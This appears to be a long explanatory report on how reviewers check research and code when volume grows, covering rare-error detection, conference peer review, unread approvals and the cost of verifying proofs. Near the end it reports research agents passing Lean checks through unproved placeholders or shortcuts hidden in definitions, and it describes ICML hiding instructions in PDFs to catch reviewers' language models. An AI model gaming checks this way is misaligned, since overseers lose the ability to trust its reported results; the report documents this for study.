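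The harm comes when readers overestimate the machine. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the time lost to additional errors is counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses about seven minutes. These figures apply when errors are common enough that even the trusting worker does some checking. Complacency in the harmful sense means trusting the work more than its accuracy justifies, and a reader who rarely checks has few chances to notice this.

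### Remedies for rarity

Slowing people down has mostly failed to help them detect rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told afterwards whether they had been right.

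Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet viewed did not make them search more thoroughly, and filming them improved their overall performance without reducing the effect of rarity. Asking which item most resembled the target removed the effect, but the effect returned as soon as people had to decide whether that item was the target. A journal that asks referees to name the weakest step in a proof may get a useful answer for the same reason, but it would still have to decide whether that step is wrong.

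Telling oneself that a search is important is not enough to avoid missing rare targets, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Rewards help somewhat more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

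The best-supported remedy is to plant test items with a known error and tell readers afterwards whether they found it. In the eye-tracking experiment, Becker and colleagues scattered 50 such items among 150 ordinary ones, and detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Their other experiments suggest that planted items work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Airports in many countries already project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

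Planted items helped only with the kind of target they contained. When students searched for two letters and every planted item contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. A laboratory that plants sign errors should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing leaked test data, and it can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

Showing people more errors can help them miss fewer, but it can also lead to more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people labelled images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images were test items with feedback. When 20% of the test items were also cancerous, people missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the test items were cancerous, people missed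 fewer but raised more false alarms. False alarms did not increase among Becker's students, perhaps because a letter is unmistakable once someone looks at it, while an odd-looking cell can still be hard to classify. Some errors in research are also obvious once a reviewer looks at them, while others remain uncertain.

Planting errors also takes up reading time. The hypothetical team reads 10 experiments a day, one of which contains an error. To make half of what it reads wrong, it would have to replace more than four of the ten with experiments it had spoiled on purpose, make them convincing, and keep them out of the results. Planting a few a month would take much less work, and Evans and colleagues suggest doing this to measure how much reviewers miss.

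Organisations can use second readers instead of planting test cases, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found to be no better than having two people read each mammogram. The benefit depends on how they combine the readers' verdicts. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the cells were cancerous and the average person missed 51% of those. A majority vote of seven people missed even more, because most voters usually misjudged a cancerous cell. If one objection is enough to stop a result, adding readers catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

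Breaks address the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, but don't change how common errors are. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, so the timing of breaks may matter. Those figures come from tasks that require continuous attention, and a reader who can pause at will may stay attentive for longer.

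### From pictures to research

Someone searching for a tool in a picture knows what it looks like and can recognise it at a glance. A reviewer often doesn't know what kind of error to look for, and may have to run code or consult another paper to confirm one. The exact miss rates from picture searches are therefore unlikely to carry over to reviewing, but the argument about the criterion should, since it requires only that the reviewer has uncertain evidence and a belief about how common errors are.

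Recent experiments on people checking AI output mostly concern complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes one where people used a coding agent to write six Python functions, some correct, some with a blatant error and some with a silent one. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and run a set of ready-made checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, 36 people were confident while missing silent errors, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the error. Errors weren't rare in the experiment, so rarity there can't explain why people missed them.

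More information about an AI agent's work does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large consequences when they were given a long record of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

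Help that includes a verdict can make review less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation with a recommended decision were worse at detecting errors in AI-generated answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), one form of AI assistance raised the accuracy of people checking facts from 71.3% to 79.3% on examples where the assistant's judgment was correct. Where its judgment was wrong, they scored 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern, with the help doing least on questions where the model had low confidence, which is where people most needed it.

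Readers could check less and lose little if they checked the right items. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that, without help, people verified a language model's wrong answers no more often than its correct ones. When they also saw an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, they reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. This was an improvement, but they still reported no search for about half of the wrong answers.

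These experiments varied what people saw but not how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how strongly the rarity of errors affects someone reading research. In the closest test, Lijo had an AI system review short financial briefs, each with nine figures to check. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence about people.

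## What happens to peer review when submissions outgrow the reviewers

Each reviewer's load depends on how many papers arrive and how many people agree to review them, and growth can change both. Machine learning conferences are a useful test case because they have grown quickly and publish their figures. In computer science, conferences review and publish full papers, much as journals do in other fields. They must decide on every paper by a fixed date, so they can't let a backlog build up. When they receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, they have to find more reviewers, turn papers away unread or settle for shallower reviews.

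### Twenty thousand papers at a time

Submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions to ICML grew faster, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). ICLR (2026) reports similar totals for its conference.

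| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 26.6% |

A fourth conference, AAAI, received 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026 and ran an AI reviewer on all of them, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

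These conferences have found a lot of reviewers, partly through rules like ICML's, which requires qualified authors to review in return for submitting. Each ICML paper gets about four reviews, and each reviewer writes about five. This works as long as papers have enough authors, and ICML's 24,661 papers had 76,159 authors. But a researcher who submitted ten agent-written papers as sole author would need nearly 40 reviews and write about five.

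A limit on submissions would directly address the imbalance between papers and reviewers. Achim cites two studies of quotas and prices for a time when manuscripts take little effort to produce. Some journals already close to submissions for part of the year, according to a source cited in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026).

Conferences also punish bad reviewing and reject some papers without review (*desk rejection*). NeurIPS can withhold reviews from authors whose own reviews are late, and in 2025 it reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, some of them because they cited publications that did not exist. Its software for finding such references raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper, which used up some of the time the software was meant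 to save.

### Different committees, different decisions

*Decision noise* means that the same paper gets different decisions from different committees. NeurIPS measured it in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues.

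A paper that one committee accepted had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is close to the usual rate at NeurIPS, about a quarter of all papers would get different decisions from the two committees. Committees choosing at random at that rate would reject 75% of each other's choices, so the real committees did better than chance.

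NeurIPS was several times larger in 2021 than in 2014, but the two figures differ by only 1.1 percentage points, which is too little to show whether growth makes decisions noisier. A tenth of a conference the size of NeurIPS in 2020 is about 950 papers, of which each committee would accept about 240. Chance alone would typically move a percentage based on 240 papers by about three points, and the 2014 sample was smaller.

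The similar figures don't show that growth is harmless either. Over seven years, better instructions or better matching of papers to reviewers could have offset the damage from heavier loads. The mix of papers may also have changed, and committees disagree more often when more papers are close to the acceptance threshold, even if reviewers are just as careful. Both experiments also came before most of the growth since 2020.

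The NeurIPS chairs believe that growth makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviews for a group of papers, and warn that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private. The chairs saw the process firsthand but did not measure how much noise any of this caused.

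A better test would vary the load on purpose. A conference could randomly assign reviewers to a group that reviews three papers each or a group that reviews six, form two committees from each group, and send the same papers to all four committees. If the two heavily loaded committees disagreed with each other more often than the two lightly loaded ones did, load would be the likely cause.

Two committees can agree because both missed the same error, so the conference would also need to plant errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified a planted error. That is far below the detection rates in the medical experiments, though the result comes from a single conference and the error may have been unusually hard to find.

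### Banning language models at random

Reviewers with too much to read can hand the work to a language model. Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of AI-generated text, estimated that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, as Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature*. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. Its chairs ran two detectors on every review. If both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated, the chairs notified the area chair, who then assessed the review's quality.

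ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned it. The other let reviewers use the models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that would make a language model include two particular phrases in its output. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 compulsory reviewers among their authors had broken the rules.

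Kim, Deng and colleagues compared the two policies in a randomised experiment. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and switched a random tenth to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the rest. On a scale from 1 to 6, the switched papers scored 3.31 on average and the rest 3.32. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, though adjusting for length halved the difference.

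They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers. The 940 papers in this comparison got almost identical scores under the two policies, and area chairs saw no difference in quality.

The experiment tested the rules, and many reviewers broke them, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of using a language model. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using one, compared with 91.5% of those under the looser policy. The gap was much smaller according to Pangram's detector, which classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% in the other group.

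In the comparison within papers, the policy probably changed the average score by no more than 0.07 points in either direction. What this implies about the effect of using a language model depends heavily on how many reviews the ban changed. If the ban changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as the survey suggests, then using a language model shifted scores by at most about 0.1 points on average. If it changed only 13% of reviews, as the detector suggests, the experiment could have missed an average shift of half a point.

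The researchers also didn't count the errors reviewers found or record how long the reviews took. Reviewers who used language models said they saved time, but the experiment can't show whether this let them review more papers just as thoroughly.

### When reviewers decline

Most journals rely on volunteers, who can refuse. Achim cites data from a major submission system where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. Over the same period, editors came to send more than twice as many invitations. The number of acceptances therefore stayed about the same, so reviewers may not be offering less time in total, but editors now have to send about twice as many invitations for each reviewer they get. The decline began before language models. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37%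 in 2015.

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, show how a shortage of reviewers could attract more submissions. In their model, a prestigious journal has a fixed number of places, and authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. If submitting costs an author *c* and publication is worth *v*, the author submits when

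probability of acceptance > *c* / *v*

If publication is worth five times what authors give up to submit, they submit when they think their chance of acceptance is above 20%. Those with weaker papers mostly don't submit, so reviewers have fewer papers to reject.

If reviews become less accurate, a weak paper is more likely to be accepted by luck, so more authors submit weak papers. Editors then have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones. Reviews become less accurate again, which attracts still more submissions.

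This loop amplifies an increase in load, but load need not grow without limit. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples, load settles at a higher level, and after a temporary surge it slowly returns to where it started. AI writing could set off the loop by lowering the burden of submitting, *c*, or by producing more papers for the same number of places. Some of that burden would remain, since *c* includes the delay an author accepts by not publishing elsewhere at once.

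Rejected papers add to the load because authors send them to other journals, where new reviewers start again. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only the best papers are submitted, and all of them are eventually published, even though reviewers spend time rejecting them first. Those rejections serve only to discourage authors with weaker papers from submitting.

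When Bergstrom and Gross added desk rejection to their model of a single journal, authors, readers and reviewers all benefited. Journals that share reviewers would probably desk-reject too few papers, because each gets the full benefit of a review while the strain on reviewers partly affects the others. Bergstrom and Gross suggest passing reviews on when a paper moves between journals, sending fewer revised papers back to reviewers, and paying reviewers. Payment might put off people who review out of duty, although recent trials of modest payments sped up reviewing.

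### Cheap production and hidden quality

Achim's model can produce a decline even if the number of researchers submitting work never rises. It rests on four main assumptions:

- Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its *scope*, meaning how broad and ambitious it is.
- Better technology makes scope cheaper to produce, and the cost of any given scope eventually approaches zero.
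- Broader work takes more time to review.
- Reviewers volunteer more time when an hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge, and the technology doesn't make their own time any cheaper.

The editor decides how deeply to review work of each scope, and wants to establish as much knowledge as possible with the available reviewer time. While ambitious projects are expensive, the editor can offer them a more valuable review without attracting weak researchers. A weak researcher will not imitate a strong one as long as

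gain from the review given to ambitious work ≤ extra cost of producing ambitious work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that imitation brings a gain of 3 units at an extra cost of 5, so it isn't worthwhile. If AI reduces the extra cost to 1, imitation becomes worthwhile and the editor has to respond. One option is to require even broader projects until the extra cost rises to 3. But reviewers then have more to read, and Achim proves that preserving a fixed gain in this way eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

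The other option is to make the reviews more alike, which gives strong work less scrutiny than would be most productive and weak work more. Once research is easy enough to produce, making it easier still does not increase the knowledge an editor can establish with the same reviewer time, and often reduces it, even if the editor combines the two options perfectly.

Reviewers notice that their time achieves less and offer less of it. In one version of the model, the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours spent, and the knowledge established rises with their square root. If the same hours establish 10% less knowledge, reviewers cut their hours by about 7%, and the total loss of knowledge grows to about 13%.

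Achim's main result is that, beyond some level of technology, making research easier to produce can't increase reviewer capacity or verified knowledge, and may reduce both. The decline stops if the editor gives up distinguishing between researchers, but under some conditions it continues indefinitely. The proof shows that this threshold exists, but not whether any field has reached it. Society could still gain overall, because the resources saved on producing research may be worth more than the lost knowledge.

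The result reverses if the editor can observe quality. Nobody can then gain by imitating stronger work, and verified knowledge and reviewer capacity stay at least as high as before when papers become easier to produce. The decline therefore happens because the editor can't tell strong work from weak. When a proof assistant has checked a formal proof, the editor comes close to observing its correctness, but still has to judge whether the theorem matters.

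Some evidence suggests that AI is making a paper's quality harder to judge. Achim cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that among manuscripts written with a language model, those with more sophisticated writing are less likely to be published, whereas the opposite holds for manuscripts written without one. This finding concerns prose, which is only part of what Achim means by scope. There is less evidence for the whole chain, from easier production of papers to reviewers withdrawing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and reviewing for *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, and note that researchers rarely observe a complete sequence of such responses in a single study.

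The last step of Achim's argument also fits conferences poorly, because compulsory reviewers can't simply offer fewer hours, but they can take less care. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models this by letting pressure from easier production of papers change reviewers' incentive to make an effort. In the ICML survey, reviewers who broke the rules on language models often gave their workload as a reason.

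Two of the four remedies Achim examines would increase the knowledge that reviewers can establish, and so encourage them to offer more time. Automatic checks of calculations, code or proofs could shorten a review of a given depth. A reliable early signal of quality that authors can't manipulate would let the editor direct reviewers to strong work without relying on scope.

Submission fees could also discourage authors from passing weak work off as ambitious, provided the fees rise with the scope of the work. Fees at journals are usually flat, which keeps some authors out but doesn't make the practice any less attractive. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. Such fees are a greater burden on researchers with less money.

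The most radical remedy is to let researchers buy reviewers' time at a market price. Weak researchers would then pay the full cost of the scrutiny they asked for, so the editor would no longer need to identify them. But paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness, and Achim acknowledges that paying for quality would require a way to judge it.

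## Approval without reading

A reviewer whose queue keeps growing can decline work, fall behind or read less closely, in the extreme case approving work unread. *Approval without reading*, often called rubber-stamping, means approving work without the examination that the approval implies. The team's rule determines what that examination is. If the rule requires only confirming that the tests passed, a reviewer who confirms this before approving has done the required examination.

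A reviewer can read a change adequately and still approve it quickly. A one-line fix takes seconds to check, and a reviewer who has already read a change has almost nothing left to check when the author resubmits it with the same content.

Reviewers may also approve quickly because they trust the author, sometimes with good reason. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers who accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". Their code may well have been fine, but if the rule requires a second person to examine each change, this is still approval without reading, because colleagues will wrongly believe that a second person has checked the code.

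An organisation can instead decide openly that some work needs no human reader. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, requires review only for non-trivial changes. Meta (2022) still required every change to be reviewed, "without exception". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that now approves and merges some of the company's low-risk changes with no human reviewer. An AI-written change can qualify if its type of task has caused no incidents for 60 days and a risk model places it in the safer half of all changes. A language model must also classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

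RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth that of other changes. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these figures don't measure what a human reader would have added. But nobody at Meta has reason to think that a person read the changes, so they are openly exempt from human review rather than approved by someone who didn't read them.

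### What an approval records

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but not whether anyone read the change or even whether a person made the decision.

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined this problem at his own company, a financial software startup with three engineers. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. Over two weeks in October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main code base, excluding routine bot updates, had such an approval and had passed the required tests. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to agents, without recording which. The 71 approvals therefore don't prove that no person looked at the changes, but to an auditor they would have appeared to be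 normal checks by a second person.

The other approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but that doesn't show how much the engineers read either. One told Manji that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The engineer also approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the code base without the fix.

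### Why a busy reviewer approves

A reviewer who is too busy but can't refuse a request may approve it just to clear the queue, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

Suppose a reviewer has time to read four changes a day closely but receives eight. One change in ten contains an error, and the reviewer finds 30% of the errors in what they read. Reading the other four would catch

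4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12 errors a day

or about one every eight working days. To get that benefit, the reviewer would have to spend twice as long reviewing every day. Leaving the four changes in the queue would hold up colleagues, who would notice at once. Approving them unread pleases everyone for now. If an error surfaces months later, the reviewer can even say, truthfully, that careful reading would probably have missed it. The organisation still bears the cost of that error, and those costs add up if every reviewer makes the same choice.

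For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to help analyse blog posts and online discussions about code review. Many writers said that heavy review loads led reviewers to skim, and that sustained loads also wore down their motivation. Some thought polished AI code made this worse because it looked safe. Some of these opinions came from companies selling review tools, and a few may be AI-generated. They offer reasons why reviewers might stop reading, but they don't measure how many do.

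### A company that doubled its output

The fullest record of review under this pressure is He and colleagues' analysis of 196,212 pull requests at the software company that told its developers to double their output. The chief technology officer set the target in June 2025 and gave them twelve months to reach it. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

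The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved most of the rest of the human-reviewed ones silently, meaning without a comment. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the shares are easier to interpret as numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, they imply roughly these totals:

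| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer, so reviewers handled most of their additional load this way.

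Some of the pull requests with no human review were openly exempt, because late in the period the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. If people approved others without reading them, those approvals would be among the silent ones, given without comment. But a reviewer who reads a pull request and finds nothing wrong may also leave no comment, and about half of all pull requests received silent approval even before the target.

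The amount of code gives more reason for suspicion. The table's figures imply that each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many human-reviewed pull requests as before. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If the reviewed ones grew as much as the rest, each reviewer would have needed about 2.7 times as long to give every line the same attention. He and colleagues have no measure of reading time, but an increase that large seems unlikely among people who were also doubling their own output.

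Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to a final decision. Reviewers may have read AI-written code more closely than other code while reading everything less closely than before.

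Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped careful review.

### What flat merge and revert rates can detect

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly in the study by He and colleagues. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because programmers should have had to undo more changes if people had stopped reading and many more errors had entered the code.

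A revert happens only after someone notices an error, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The revert rate therefore includes obvious failures quickly but omits leaked data, weak security or a slightly wrong calculation until someone discovers them. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate. If volume triples in a year, a revert made three months after the original change is divided by a monthly total about a third larger than when the change was made.

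Suppose careless approval let through two additional errors per hundred changes, and a tenth of those errors led to a revert within the study period. The revert rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed amid monthly variation, even though 100,000 such changes would let through 2,000 additional errors.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to fix their own work. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been generally busier. This check can miss errors that a colleague fixes or that surface later, and the data don't record whether a fix concerned the same file.

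The merge rate is the weakest of these measures. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. A steady rate shows that work was still being merged, but the rate would also stay high if reviewers approved everything without reading it.

To learn whether quality suffered, somebody would have to closely examine random samples of changes from before and after the target and compare the errors. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether AI reviewers made up for the lost human reading or errors remain undiscovered. Careless review may also do less harm than expected. *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* found little to no correlation between poor review practices and signs of bad design in the code, though badly designed code can still work correctly.

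### Agents' pull requests in open source

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied public GitHub projects, where nobody had set a target for output. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

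Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they got used to approving and inspected less. They favour the last, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would approve more of it and comment on it less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out.

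*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) compared agents' pull requests from the same collection with human-written ones from the same projects. Recorded human participation was nearly identical, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. The study counted silent approvals as no review, so it can't show how many people read the code and said nothing.

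A third study, by Agarwal and colleagues, found the opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Whether people review agents' work more or less often than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer's reading is a review because an agent wrote the code, but a developer who asked for the change may accept it more readily than a colleague would.

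None of these results contradicts the company's experience. Open-source developers may have started giving at least some review to more of the agents' work, while the company's reviewers commented on a smaller share of their agents' work.

Developers' own accounts are also mixed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described checking more deeply since AI-written pull requests became common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a risky command, without close review. Permitting an agent to act is a different decision from accepting finished work, but the survey suggests that developers will admit to approving things they haven't examined closely.

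### Signs of approval without reading

Very little time spent on a long change is the most direct warning sign of approval without reading. Meta tracked the total time reviewers spent looking at each change, which it called "Eyeball Time", to make sure that efforts to speed up review didn't encourage this. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) defines Meta's measure of reviewing time as time on the review page. A page left open during lunch would look like careful reading, while an engineer who read the code in another program would seem to have skipped it. Reviewing time also has to be compared with the size of the change, since ten minutes is about 17 seconds a line for a 35-line change but only about 10 seconds a line for 61 lines.

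Eye tracking is a more direct measure of reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), programmers looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated than at the same code without a label. They spent 15 seconds (60%) longer on one complex 25-line section. This is good evidence that AI code doesn't automatically make people careless, but participants in an experiment don't face a growing queue of colleagues' work.

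The time between submission and approval is a poor measure of how long reviewers spend reading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined. The rise was probably due to pull requests waiting longer before anyone opened them.

*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* ("LGTM" means "looks good to me") found that 64.7% of pull requests across five large projects had reviews without comments. These reviews were superficial 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments. A fall in comments is therefore worth investigating, but approval without comments is too common to be a reliable sign of superficial review by itself. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports that 46% of pull requests merged since January 2023 were approved without comments. This is weak evidence because Graphite sells review software and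 its data may not represent other teams, but it agrees with the other figures.

Long comments don't prove that anyone read the code either. At Manji's company, an engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The changes totaled 1,325 lines, which would take more than six hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The engineer may have read them earlier, but agents can draft such reviews, so neither the timing nor the comments show whether the engineer read the code.

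Yu and colleagues suggest a second look when one reviewer approves many changes in a row. If one change in ten contains an error, a reviewer who reads every change, finds 30% of errors and raises no false alarms will object to only 3% of changes. That reviewer has about a 40% chance of approving 30 in a row, so a run of that length is weak evidence that someone isn't reading.

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices what is in the work, but missing one is weak evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. A careful reader who catches 30% of planted errors has only about a 3% chance of missing ten in a row, so it takes roughly ten to distinguish such a reader from someone who never opens the file. Two would be enough if the errors were so obvious that 90% of readers would notice each one, but finding them would show only that the reviewer had looked at the work, not that they had read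 it carefully. A reviewer could also pass either test without reading anything, by forwarding the errors that an AI reviewer had found.

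## What it costs to check a proof, an experiment, a program or an argument

*Verification cost* is the expert time and other resources needed to establish that one result is correct to a stated standard. The time needed varies enormously between kinds of work, and the time reviewers actually spend can be less. The *BMJ*'s reviewers, for example, spent about two hours on a paper but missed most of its major errors.

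Someone checking a result may also want to know more than whether it is correct. There are four questions to separate:

- Is it correct? The steps of a proof have to follow from one another, and the numbers in a table have to come from the data.
- Does it show what its author claims? A correct theorem can be weaker than the abstract promises.
- Is it new?
- Does it matter?

The four questions can have different answers. A mechanical check, such as running a test, is most useful for judging correctness, and how much it settles depends on the kind of work. AI systems can offer opinions on all four, but then somebody has to find out how reliable those opinions are.

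### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. People can audit this program because it is small, and anyone can rerun it. If it accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the theorem follows from the definitions, and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

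Ordinary reading does not give this assurance. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used result published in 2010. Nobody found the gap in its proof for thirteen years. Mathematicians have since found a new proof and checked it in Lean.

Agents can still cheat. Lean has a placeholder that lets a proof assume a result without proving it, and one audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled because they relied on it. This is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, but that list doesn't show a shortcut hidden in a definition. In one group of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by means of such a shortcut. Honest mistakes can also get past Lean. In a formalisation of kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement that was true but almost trivial, because the class of functions it described contained only the zero function,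 as a human reviewer noticed.

Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, which usually takes much less reading than the proof does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results found by an unreleased model, each with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. A reader would also have to read the definitions behind those statements.

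A short statement can be hard to check. For a 2025 benchmark, language models translated problems into Lean. An automatic comparison of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found errors in the remaining ones.

### A Lean proof that doesn't match the paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. Independent review of the 166-page paper was still incomplete when they wrote later that month.

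Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, together with its first *m* derivatives, in terms of the equation's input:

paper: size of solution up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of input up to *m* + 4 derivatives

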